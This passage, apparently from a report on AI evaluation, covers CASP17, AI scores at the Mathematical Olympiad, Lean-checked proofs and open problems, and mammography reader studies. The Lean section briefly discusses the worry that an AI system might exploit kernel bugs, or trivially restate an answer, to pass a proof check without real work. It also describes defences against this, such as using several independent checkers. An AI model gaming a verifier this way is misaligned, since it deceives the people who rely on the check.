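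The choice of categories does not appear to favour the donor. CASP (2026) says CASP17 mainly aims to encourage breakthroughs where deep learning "has yet to deliver". The categories include antibody complexes, RNA, molecules that take several shapes, and proteins that are very large or have few known relatives. AlphaFold had done badly in most of these areas.

On 30 November 2026, the day the CASP17 conference opened in Rome, the Chinese news agency Xinhua published *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026). The article reported that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin had taken several first places, including those for single proteins and antibody complexes. The team's system runs several prediction programs side by side and selects the best of the resulting models. The news came from the supercomputer centre, and the article gives rankings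 but no accuracy scores. From the rankings alone, a reader can tell that the team did better than its rivals, but not whether anyone can now predict antibody complexes as accurately as a laboratory can measure them.

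## Marking by examiners: the International Mathematical Olympiad

CASP's assessors could calculate a score from the positions of atoms, but a mathematical proof written in ordinary language has to be read by someone who understands the problem and can check that each step follows. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students, has a careful procedure for marking proofs. Between 2024 and 2026, AI companies used its problems, and in some cases its examiners, to support claims about their systems.

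### How examiners mark a student's paper

Under the IMO's *Regulations*, each country sends up to six contestants. They have four and a half hours to solve three problems on each of two consecutive days, and may use only writing and drawing instruments. Each problem is worth 7 points, so the maximum score is 42.

The contest is close to a blind test. Participating countries propose new problems, and the team leaders choose six from a confidential shortlist a few days before the first paper. The leaders must not contact their contestants until the second paper is over.

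Before the exam, a group of examiners called coordinators prepares a marking scheme for each problem that sets out how many points each kind of partial progress earns, and the countries' team leaders approve it. After the exam, the leaders and the coordinators read the answers separately. Two coordinators then meet the leader and deputy leader of each country to agree on the scores. If they can't agree, the dispute goes to the head examiner for that problem, then to the chief coordinator, and finally to all the leaders.

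vEnhance (2025), in *IMO 2024 and 2025*, describes the process from the inside. The writer is Evan Chen, who coaches the US team and was a coordinator in both years. His 2024 problem involved a snail called Turbo who must cross a grid containing hidden monsters, one in each row except the first and last and no two in the same column. Contestants had to find the smallest number of attempts that guarantees a crossing, which is three. The solution has an easier case and a harder one, depending on whether the first monster Turbo meets is at the edge of the grid. The scheme gave one point for the main idea in each case. Most answers got 0, 1 or 7, and Chen spent several meetings explaining to leaders exactly what earned the single point.

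The written schemes don't cover every mistake. In 2025 Chen's group argued at length about a deduction that he thinks no student made, while some mistakes that students did make were missing from the scheme. For instance, it mattered whether a student had proved a statement for some prime number, for all sufficiently large primes or for all odd primes. Examiners need to discuss such cases with one another so that every student loses the same number of points for the same mistake.

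At most half the contestants normally win medals, and gold, silver and bronze are awarded roughly in the ratio 1:2:3, so about one contestant in twelve wins gold. The score needed for gold changes from year to year, and was 35 in 2025 and 29 in 2026. A machine with a gold-medal score has done about as well as the top twelfth of a very strong group of teenagers, but has not necessarily beaten the best of them.

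### Criteria fixed in advance

In 2019 a group of computer scientists and mathematicians announced the IMO Grand Challenge, to build an AI system that could win a gold medal. The system would have to receive and answer the problems in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It would have the same time as the students, no internet access and no chance of partial credit. Its developers would have to release the program publicly before the first day of the contest, so that others could repeat the run. None of the results from 2024 or 2025 met all of these terms.

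Forecasters used looser criteria. In late 2021 the researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who disagreed about how suddenly AI would improve, recorded predictions for the contests through 2025. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold and a 4% chance that one would solve the hardest problem on a paper. Yudkowsky put the chance of gold at 16% or more. Separating the two events was useful because in 2025 several companies' systems solved enough problems for gold without solving the hardest one.

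### Three years of results

In 2024 Google DeepMind gave the problems to two systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, which solved four of the six and scored 28, one point short of gold. Two mathematicians, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, marked the answers for the company. There was little doubt about the marks, since a computer had already checked the proofs, but the conditions were very different from those of the exam. In *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, Google's announcement of the following year's result, Luong and Lockhart (2025) acknowledge that experts first translated the 2024 problems into formal languages and that the computation took two to three days.

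The 2025 system, a version of Gemini Deep Think, read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the students' time limit. It solved five problems completely and scored 35. IMO coordinators marked the answers, and the IMO president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the score and said the graders had found the solutions clear and precise. Google had given the system a collection of good solutions to other mathematics problems and general hints for approaching IMO problems.

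OpenAI announced the same score, for the same five problems, two days before Google. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that OpenAI had not officially entered. OpenAI ran the test itself, giving its model two sessions of four and a half hours without internet or other tools. Three former IMO medallists marked each proof independently, according to an OpenAI statement in BGNES's *Humans beat AI in prestigious math competition* (2025).

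ByteDance Seed (2025), the research division of TikTok's owner, reported an IMO-certified score of 30, enough for silver. Its system worked in Lean for three days on problems that people had translated by hand. On problem 1 it found the right construction but no proof, and the examiners gave it 2 points. It completed the proof after searching for another four days. Full marks for that problem would have raised its total to 35, enough for gold, so its medal depended on how much time it was allowed.

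In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Xiaohongshu (also called RedNote) and Huawei, each announced a perfect score of 42. According to an AFP report in The Standard, technology companies had to submit answers within a set time and received the problems only after the students had taken the exam. Xiaohongshu said that the rules prohibited human intervention and that the IMO's organisers had marked its answers.

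| Year | Company | Score | Time | Human help with the problems | Who marked the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Google DeepMind | 28 | Up to three days | Translation into formal languages | Two mathematicians, for the company |
| 2025 | Google DeepMind | 35 | 4½ hours per paper | General hints written beforehand | IMO coordinators |
| 2025 | OpenAI | 35 | 4½ hours per paper | None reported | Three former medallists, for the company |
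| 2025 | ByteDance | 30 | Three days | Translation into Lean | IMO examiners |
| 2026 | Xiaohongshu and Huawei | 42 each | Limit set for AI entries | None allowed | IMO organisers, according to Xiaohongshu |

The rise from 28 to 42 understates the progress because the conditions also became stricter. The earlier system needed the problems translated for it and took three days, whereas the later one read them itself and finished in a few hours.

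It is less clear which systems earned the 2026 scores. Richard Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, credited the model dots-note-3.0. But van Weelie (2026), in *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview*, points out that the developers had used a branch of the model inside a specially built program that repeatedly generated proofs and used tools to evaluate and improve them. The model that Xiaohongshu released for public download in August is a different version and comes without that program. 0dev's *Huawei's Xiaoyi AI Assistant Wins Gold at IMO 2026 with Perfect Score* describes Huawei's entry as a system of agents built on the company's openPangu 2.0 Pro model.

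The IMO does not seem to have published its own account of the 2026 AI results. Its *News* (2026) page covers the closing ceremony, OpenAI's offer of free ChatGPT subscriptions to gold medallists and the Fields Medals won by two former contestants, but does not mention AI scores. Public evidence about how the official process worked that year therefore comes mainly from the companies that did well in it.

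### The 2025 dispute

Neither the IMO's regulations nor the additional rules for 2026 have a clause on AI entries. The rules did allow deputy leaders and some observers to sit the paper in 2026 under conditions set by the host, but did not count them as participants.

Without public rules, each company had its own understanding with the organisers. ByteDance took part by official invitation. Google said it was in the first group of companies whose results the IMO had officially graded. Noam Brown of OpenAI said the IMO had emailed the company about two months beforehand to propose a version of the contest in Lean (quoted in Willison's blog post, also titled *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). OpenAI declined because it was working on reasoning in ordinary language, and Brown said nobody had offered it a version in ordinary language.

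Some of the examiners were unhappy with how the companies behaved. *IMO 2025* (2025), an account by a volunteer who helped set and mark the problems, says that employees of one AI company brought laptops to the dinner after the closing ceremony and asked graders to mark their model's solutions "then and there". The volunteer describes claims that solutions had been "officially graded" as misrepresentations at best, because consulting a few coordinators is very different from marking through channels that all the officials have endorsed.

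That is a serious complaint about the procedure, but the account does not name the company with the laptops, so it can't show that the examiners marked Google's answers this way. Dolinar's public confirmation is good evidence that the IMO as an organisation endorsed Google's score. Neither the IMO nor Google explained how many coordinators had read the answers, whether they had used the confidential marking schemes, or who had argued the marks with them, as a leader does for a student.

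These omissions matter less for a complete proof than for a partial one. Google and OpenAI published their solutions, so any mathematician could look for mistakes, much as chess players could replay Deep Blue's games. The former medallists who marked OpenAI's answers could recognise a complete proof without the official scheme, but they would have had more trouble deciding between 2 points and 3 for an unfinished one. But both companies' systems scored exactly 35, the minimum for gold, so losing a single point would have made the result silver. Chen says the scheme for problem 3 was so harsh that coordinators had to call over the head examiner several times to assure leaders that it really was that strict.

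Reading a proof can't establish how it was produced. According to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, Dolinar said the IMO could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computing power they had used, whether people had been involved and whether anyone could reproduce the results. Luong and Lockhart end Google's announcement with a similar caveat, saying the IMO had confirmed that the answers were complete and correct but had not reviewed the system or the process behind them. Invigilators in the room check that students taking the exam work alone. No outsider did this for the AI systems, so readers had to rely on the companies for that part of the claim.

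Terence Tao, a mathematician who won an IMO gold medal as a child, explained why these conditions matter by imagining a team leader who helps the students. The leader could give them several days for each problem, rewrite the problems in a more convenient form, let them use textbooks, let all six work together, or offer hints when they got stuck. The leader could also have each student write an answer and submit only the best one. Tao thought that with this kind of help, students who would not normally win even a bronze medal might reach gold. He said he would not comment on self-reported results from AI competitors whose methods had not been disclosed before the contest.

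The last kind of help is surprisingly powerful. Suppose each of six students has a 30% chance of solving a problem, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.7⁶ = 0.88

so a leader who can recognise a correct proof turns a 30% chance into an 88% one. Gemini Deep Think explores several possible solutions at the same time before giving one answer, which is similar, except that the system makes the choice itself. That seems a fair way for a machine to work, just as a student may try three approaches on scrap paper. But it means that the score belongs to the whole system with a particular amount of computing power, and in 2025 the companies did not say how much they had used.

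The timing of the announcements caused more anger than the marking. OpenAI published its result on the evening of the closing ceremony, and the volunteer grader complained that the students deserved the attention for much longer than an hour. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said his company had waited because the IMO's board had asked AI labs not to share results until independent experts had verified them and the students had received the acclaim they deserved. Brown replied that an IMO board member had asked OpenAI only to wait until after the award ceremony, and that it had done so. Both accounts could be true, since nobody had published a rule. A race to announce first gave the companies a reason to want quick marking, though the timing does not affect whether the proofs were correct.

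### A paper with five accessible problems and one very hard one

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, accepted the scores but argued in *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) that they were poor evidence of progress. It used Evan Chen's difficulty ratings for olympiad problems, where 5 is easy by IMO standards and 50 is "brutal".

| Problem in 2025 | Subject | Difficulty rating | Solved by Google's and OpenAI's systems |
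|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Yes |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Yes |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Yes |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Yes |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Yes |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | No |

An International Mathematical Olympiad paper normally has two easy problems, two of medium difficulty and two hard ones. This one had five problems rated 25 or below, which was true of only one other paper since 2000. Only two other problems in that period had been as hard as the sixth. The results therefore showed only that the systems' ability lay somewhere in the wide range between "medium" and "brutal".

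Older systems had already reached the lower end of that range. In May 2025 Google reported that an earlier version of Deep Think had solved a problem rated 30 from the US national olympiad, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 at the 2024 IMO. MathArena, a project that tests models on newly published contest problems, also tested models released before the 2025 IMO on that year's problems. Counting the best of four attempts at each problem, the top scorer, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved the one rated 25 and got significant partial credit on two others. To get this result, MathArena had the model write 32 solutions for each attempt and judge them against one another in a knockout tournament.

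Problem 6 asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a grid of 2,025 by 2,025 squares so that exactly one square in each row and each column stays uncovered. The answer is 2,112, which no AI system found. An obvious arrangement uses 4,048 tiles, so contestants had to find one that uses only 2,112 and prove that no arrangement uses fewer.

The ratings are one person's judgement, but the students' results support them. Willison reports that only six of the 630 contestants fully solved problem 6, and that 55 others got some points for it. According to Chen, 45 students scored 35. Chen had expected high medal cut-offs since he first tried problem 3 and wrote out a solution in about an hour. He normally considers himself lucky to solve a problem in that position within four and a half hours.

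Epoch AI credits the systems with being reliable. Each could submit only one answer per problem, and all five proofs were free of logical gaps. This is a significant achievement, because no program can check a proof written in ordinary language, and a model that often writes plausible but faulty arguments would have lost points. The strong case against reading much else into the 2025 scores concerns how much the systems had improved, not whether they could do gold-medal work on that exam.

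The systems' performance at the Olympiad was not superhuman. Five students got full marks, and more than twenty scored above the systems' 35. BGNES reported the same results under the headline that humans had beaten AI, although only the best contestants had done so.

### Full marks in 2026

The 2026 paper was a better test, and Epoch AI's objection to the 2025 results doesn't apply to it. The lower gold cut-off in 2026 suggests that the paper was harder overall for people. The British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026) shows that one member of the UK team scored the maximum of 42, while the other five got at most one point each on problem 3 and on problem 6. One of those five still won gold, with four complete solutions and one point on problem 6. A system that solved every problem therefore solved at least two that most of the UK team, which finished equal eighth in the world,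 did not.

But 42 is the maximum score, and seven of the 666 students also reached it. The scores alone show, at most, that the systems did as well as the best students on this exam.

Six problems are also a small sample. Solving all six gives a 95% confidence interval, by the Wilson formula, of 61% to 100% for a system's success rate on similar problems. Solving five, the result from 2025, gives 44% to 97%. A system that solves 80% of such problems would still get full marks 26% of the time. If three equally good systems entered, the chance that at least one got full marks would be 60%. The public might hear only about that one, because AI companies can usually withhold poor results, whereas the IMO publishes the scores of students who do badly.

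Selective reporting probably does not fully explain the 2026 results, because other systems also did well. AFP reports that the investor Deedy Das gave the problems to four leading systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and Axiom Math (whose solutions a computer can check), and that all four scored 42. His test was unofficial, but if six systems get full marks on the same exam, it can no longer rank them. Das concluded that leading AI had "officially moved well past IMO math".

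The human baseline is also limited, because contestants must be school students under about twenty, so the seven who got full marks are the best of a restricted group. They may still be close to the best people at this task, though not the best mathematicians, because they train for it intensively and, as Chen's remark about his own chances suggests, even experienced adults find the hardest problems difficult in the time allowed. According to Scientific American, research problems can take nine years rather than the exam's nine hours, and an exam whose answers the setters already know can't test whether a machine can solve such problems.

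### Contests with written rules for machines

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest held in Bolivia later that summer, also had AI entrants. Minutes published by the IOI (2025) record that a committee member warned colleagues about the "immense backlash" at the IMO, and that the committee then agreed on terms for announcements. Companies had to wait a week after the closing ceremony and get the organisers' approval before announcing results. Those that competed on site could say that staff had verified there was no meaningful human interaction, while those that competed online had to say that nobody had verified or supervised this, although they had followed the same time and submission limits as the students. This wording is more informative than "officially graded" because it separates the score from the conditions under which it was achieved.

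The arrangement was hurried. When the committee first discussed it at the contest, no company had signed an agreement, and some delegates complained that they still didn't know what was happening. The committee also noted that AI companies were paying it substantial sums under private sponsorship agreements.

The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI) had more time to prepare. For its August 2026 contest in Astana, the IOAI (2026) published rules for a separate track in which AI systems wrote programs to solve machine-learning tasks like the students'. Each system had two six-hour sessions of three tasks each, and a common platform scored every submission on the same hardware. People could start the run and restart a failed service, but could not correct or improve an answer. Entrants had to declare whether they had used the internet, search tools, multiple agents or prompts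 written by people, and were expected to publish the time, cost and amount of text each solution had required. The organisers wanted the cost figures partly to rank systems that tied on quality, which the IMO has no way to do.

Only open or publicly available models could win awards, because the jury had to be able to reproduce the results. Internal models could appear in the ranking for reference. Under this rule, neither Google's nor OpenAI's experimental model of 2025 could have won a medal. The organisers also asked for confidential records of each run. IOAI's *AI Model Track* lists the required contents, including timestamped inputs and outputs, every use of a tool and any instructions written by people. Such records would be much harder to fake than a short statement that nobody had intervened, but they still came from the entrants, who ran the systems on their own computers.

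Entrants could not withdraw after a session, but they had 48 hours after seeing their results to choose whether to appear under a pseudonym, which meant giving up any medal. A company could therefore keep its name off a poor result, but the full ranking would still show how many systems had done badly. Each company could also nominate a representative to the jury, subject to approval, although the olympiad's own committee and board still made the binding decisions.

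The track was much less suited to comparing machines with people. The organisers scored each system relative to the best AI result on each task and published only percentiles, so a gold medal showed that a system had beaten other AI systems, not that it had reached the standard of a student gold medallist. They reserved any comparison with the students for themselves. Their rules also state that a place in the ranking does not certify the model and that nobody should rely on it as evidence that the model suits any particular use.

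## Proofs checked by computer and solutions to open problems

An examiner can give full marks to a proof that contains a mistake. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. After years of checking, the referees were still only 99% certain it was correct. Hales then led a project to turn it into a formal proof, one written in a language so exact that a small program can check every step. The project took about 20 person-years, he recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). AI systems now do this kind of work much faster. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days.

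Anyone with a powerful enough computer can recheck a formal proof, so nobody has to trust its author or an examiner. But the check shows only that a particular formal statement follows from the axioms, and people still have to decide what that statement means.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics, and the most popular of its kind among mathematicians. Someone first translates the theorem into Lean, using definitions from a shared library called Mathlib where possible. Hales puts the library at nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions. A person or an AI system then writes the proof as code. A very simple theorem takes two lines:

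```
theorem two_add_two : 2 + 2 = 4 := by
  rfl
```

The first line gives the theorem's name and, after the colon, its statement. The second line is the proof. Its command, `rfl`, is short for "reflexivity" and is used when the two sides are equal by definition. Lean expands the command into a complete proof and passes it to the kernel, the small program that accepts or rejects it.

The definition of addition has two rules: n + 0 = n, and n + (m + 1) = (n + m) + 1. Using the second rule twice and then the first turns 2 + 2 into (2 + 1) + 1, which is the definition of 4, so the kernel accepts the proof. If the first line had ended in 5, the two sides would not match and the kernel would reject the proof.

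Longer proofs work the same way. To apply a theorem about primes greater than 2 to a number p, the code must include proofs that p is prime and that p is greater than 2. The kernel rejects the code if either proof is missing, a gap that a human reader might overlook.

Lean also has a placeholder, `sorry`, for unfinished proofs. Abramov (2025), in *The Math Is Haunted*, calls it a universal proof because it can stand in for a proof of any statement. Even 2 + 2 = 5 would compile with `sorry` as its proof, although Lean would print a warning, so a file that compiles does not necessarily contain a complete proof.

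### What people still have to trust

After a proof passes the check, people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant, that nobody added extra axioms, and that the kernel is sound, meaning that it never accepts an invalid proof.

The formal statement of a problem causes the most trouble. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, has pointed out a difficulty with questions that ask for a value, such as the tiling problem from the 2025 olympiad, whose answer was 2,112. In a formal language, "the smallest number of tiles that works" is already a well-defined number. A program could submit that phrase as its answer and prove it correct in one line, because it would only have to prove that the smallest number equals itself. The kernel would accept this proof, but an examiner would give it no points, so someone has to check that the answer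 is an explicit number.

AxiomProver, a system from the company Axiom Math, produced Lean-checked solutions to all six problems of the 2026 olympiad. Because Lean checks the proofs, nobody has to argue over partial credit or search for gaps, as examiners did with other systems' written answers. But somebody still has to confirm that the six formal statements match the exam paper, and the proofs don't show how long the system took or how much help it had.

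Buzzard's post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his blog Xena, gives a formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The statement is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake is fairly harmless because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous. For example, a theorem that assumes a number is both greater than 3 and less than 2 can be proved whatever its conclusion is.

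Some statements are also very long. Axiom Math's formal classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, most of them outside Mathlib. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that the system proved it. The proof is good evidence against some errors, such as a definition that leaves a real group off the list, because that would make the theorem false, but it is weaker evidence against a definition that lets in too much.

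Sometimes the code proves a different theorem from the one in the paper. OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers in October 2026, and Buzzard counted 290 theorems that came with Lean code. In about 38 cases, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper announced a proof of Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covered only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered more, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed that the proof of the conjecture itself had been checked.

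Extra axioms are easier to detect. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and ordinary mathematics needs only three standard ones. An author who can't prove a difficult earlier result may add it as an axiom, which is sometimes reasonable. But Rute (2025) warned in a forum for Lean users that every axiom makes a proof "twice as hard to trust".

The kernel is a program and can have bugs. AI models became good at finding them in 2026, and *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike of discoveries in Lean's kernel and other checkers. People began to worry that an AI system might exploit a bug instead of finding a proof. Breitner had not seen an AI system try this without being told to. The usual defence is to run a proof through several checkers written by different people, which are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner went further and wrote a checker, con-leche, with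 a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. The formal proof assumes that standard set theory is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians do.

### A checked theorem and an unchecked paper

When a written proof comes with a Lean version, the check applies only to the Lean version. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked an OpenAI model to write in Lean a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². The model replaced this with the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so its Lean proof was valid even though the written proof was not.

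They found similar mismatches in one of the best-known results of 2026, OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in a finite time. At one point OpenAI's paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean theorem needs five. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct. The mismatch therefore has little bearing on whether AI solved the problem, but it matters to a mathematician who wants to reuse the paper's version of that step, which nobody has checked by computer.

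### Open problems as a human baseline

An open problem already has a human baseline, because experts have tried and failed to solve it. This baseline can be very demanding, since those experts had years to work, could use any tool they liked and often badly wanted to succeed. An open problem also has no published answer for a model to memorise. And a company can't inflate the result by hiding failed attempts, as it can with an exam score, because a proof found on the thousandth attempt is as valid as one found on the first.

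However, improving on the best known result means less when few people have worked on the problem, and many problems are open because hardly anyone has tried them. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes a test of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, on 67 problems. The system slightly improved the best known solution to 23 of them and matched it on 36. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians who ran the test, said that an expert might have obtained any one of these results with a few months' work. AlphaEvolve's achievement was to obtain so many in a short time, which supports a claim about speed and breadth rather than depth.

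Some problems described as open have already been solved. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive, Kevin Weil, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues these problems, objected that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved them. Weil deleted the claim. Finding those papers was useful, since Bloom had missed them, but it was a success at searching the literature, and the human baseline for solving the problems was a published proof.

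Lean would not have caught this mistake, because a formal proof of an old theorem is just as valid as a proof of a new one. People who know the field have to check originality separately. The newsletter The AI Architect reports a complaint from Steven Miller of Yeshiva University that one of OpenAI's proofs, about packing spheres, reuses an argument from his 2016 paper without citing it. The complaint does not affect whether the theorem is true, but if Miller is right, the AI system deserves less of the credit.

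### Three results from November 2026

The Riemann hypothesis has about the strongest human baseline in mathematics. It concerns the zeta function, which for large enough s is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and which mathematicians extend to other complex numbers. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that, apart from a known set at the negative even numbers, every point where the function equals zero has real part ½. The hypothesis controls how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, notes that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove it for more than 160 years, and that a $1 million prize was on offer.

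Anthropic had already reported that an unreleased version of Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but raised the proportion of zeros known to satisfy it from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) points out that every year people claim to have proved the hypothesis, and they are almost always wrong. Without Lean, few experts would have started reading a proof of this length.

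The Alpöge/Claude proof of the Riemann Hypothesis took a day to certify. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved the expert-vetted version of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, so Alpöge had not chosen the formal statement himself. Several proof checkers, including con-leche, then accepted the proof. In a separate check at the University of Waterloo, Rubinstein found that it used only Lean's three standard axioms (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

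A 940-page proof of the same hypothesis, written by Alessandro Masullo without AI, appeared on the same day. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that an expert had been reading Masullo's proof for months. Within about eight hours of its release, several readers had found problems in it using AI models.

There is little doubt that the hypothesis is true, but it is less clear what the proof certifies about Claude. Torres, summarising Quanta's reporting, contrasts Alpöge's months of expert-guided work with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. A specialist working with Claude did what no specialist had done alone, but the proof does not show that Claude could have done it without him.

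The polynomial Hirsch conjecture concerns the many-dimensional shapes that arise in optimization. It held that one can walk along the edges of such a shape from any corner to any other in a number of steps that grows only moderately with the shape's dimension and number of faces. OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof on 24 November, and the optimization researcher Sophie Huiberts reported that it had passed Lean's check. The human baseline was strong here too, since Huiberts called the conjecture one of the two big open problems in her field, and mathematicians had organised a public online collaboration to work on it in 2010.

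Lean also checked the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much a quantum computer can gain over a classical one on typical inputs. A system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. Scott Aaronson, one of the two researchers who posed the conjecture, wrote that human experts had gone through and understood the proof. Probably far fewer people had tried this problem than the Riemann hypothesis, so the human baseline is weaker. But the evidence that the statement and the argument are both right is unusually good, because Lean's kernel and the experts could each catch mistakes the other would miss.

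### Truth and understanding

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician involved in the work on Navier–Stokes, called that result "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment" (quoted in De Toffoli and Duede, *After Math*, 2026). The comparison fits the shock to the profession, but many mathematicians deny that settling conjectures is the purpose of mathematics in the way that winning is the purpose of a chess match.

Three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration objecting to companies using famous problems as a benchmark. They accept that AI can now solve major open problems, but argue that a solution is only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding. Tao (2026), one of the signatories, introduced the declaration in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*.

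This objection concerns how well AI helps people understand mathematics, a task for which there is no kernel and no agreed score. A company that has certified its system at proving theorems has not certified it at this task. The objection does not question whether the theorems are true, and it gives no reason to reject a claim that AI has proved something experts could not.

Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that the medallists' objections "will not age well". He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that people can work together to interpret a machine's proof, as they already do with human proofs too long for one person to absorb. This seems plausible, though how long it takes will vary greatly. Tao ranked three AI-assisted results by how far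 people had "digested" them in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), with a readable proof about idealised fluids first and the Riemann proof last.

Aaronson expects distilling the ideas in the Riemann proof to take years. Five days after the proof's release, a group at Anthropic posted a Lean version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length, and it passed the same kinds of check. By then, Rubinstein's guide for human readers had reached 265 pages. It reduced the hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims but didn't prove any of them outright.

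## Comparing algorithms with doctors on stored medical images

A mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) alone can't show for certain whether a woman has cancer. Finding out takes a biopsy or years of follow-up. The usual way to compare a diagnostic algorithm with doctors is a reader study, in which both interpret the same stored images and researchers score them against answers obtained separately. This is cheap and puts no patient at risk, because the results don't affect anybody's treatment. Three such comparisons, published between 2016 and 2020, became the best-known evidence that algorithms could match or beat specialists.

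### Images, doctors and answers

*Artificial intelligence system reduces false-positive findings* compared an algorithm with ten specialist radiologists on 663 selected breast ultrasound exams, covering 1,024 breasts. The radiologists rated how suspicious each breast looked. They saw the patient's age, measurements of suspicious areas and the technologist's notes about any lump or pain, none of which the algorithm received. The reference standard for 608 of the breasts was a biopsy, which found cancer in 73. The other 416 had looked benign both originally and at a follow-up one to two years later.

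Most reader studies have only a handful of doctors, but *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025) had a human baseline of 1,258 trained readers, using their assessments from a British quality-assurance scheme. The researchers also checked whether each reader had marked the right spot. Without that check, a reader who marks a harmless patch in a breast with a tumour elsewhere gets full credit.

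Researchers can instead use the decisions that doctors made when the patients were first screened. These decisions show how doctors behave at work, but the doctors may have had information that the algorithm was not given. The radiologists who first read the Swedish images used in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, for example, knew about each woman's earlier biopsies and any symptoms she had reported.

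The radiologists' original decisions also affect the reference standard, because women they recalled were much more likely to have a biopsy. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* examined 949 cancers found at screening and 305 interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a negative screening result. The algorithm gave its highest score to 92.7% of the cancers found at screening but only 40.0% of the interval cancers. If it had flagged a tumour that the radiologists missed and that remained undiagnosed throughout the follow-up, the researchers would have counted a correct answer as a false alarm.

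### Sensitivity, specificity and the area under the curve

Suppose 1,000 women attend screening and 10 of them have cancer. An algorithm gives each mammogram a score, and the clinic recalls every woman whose score is above a threshold. The results might look like this:

| Threshold | Cancers found | Healthy women recalled | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 6 of 10 | 30 of 990 | 60% | 97% |
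| Middle | 8 of 10 | 99 of 990 | 80% | 90% |
| Lenient | 9 of 10 | 297 of 990 | 90% | 70% |

With a lower threshold, the clinic finds more cancers (higher sensitivity) but clears fewer healthy women (lower specificity). At the middle threshold, the clinic recalls 107 women, 8 of whom have cancer. Accuracy would be a poor measure here, since a reader who cleared everybody would be right 99% of the time while finding no cancers.

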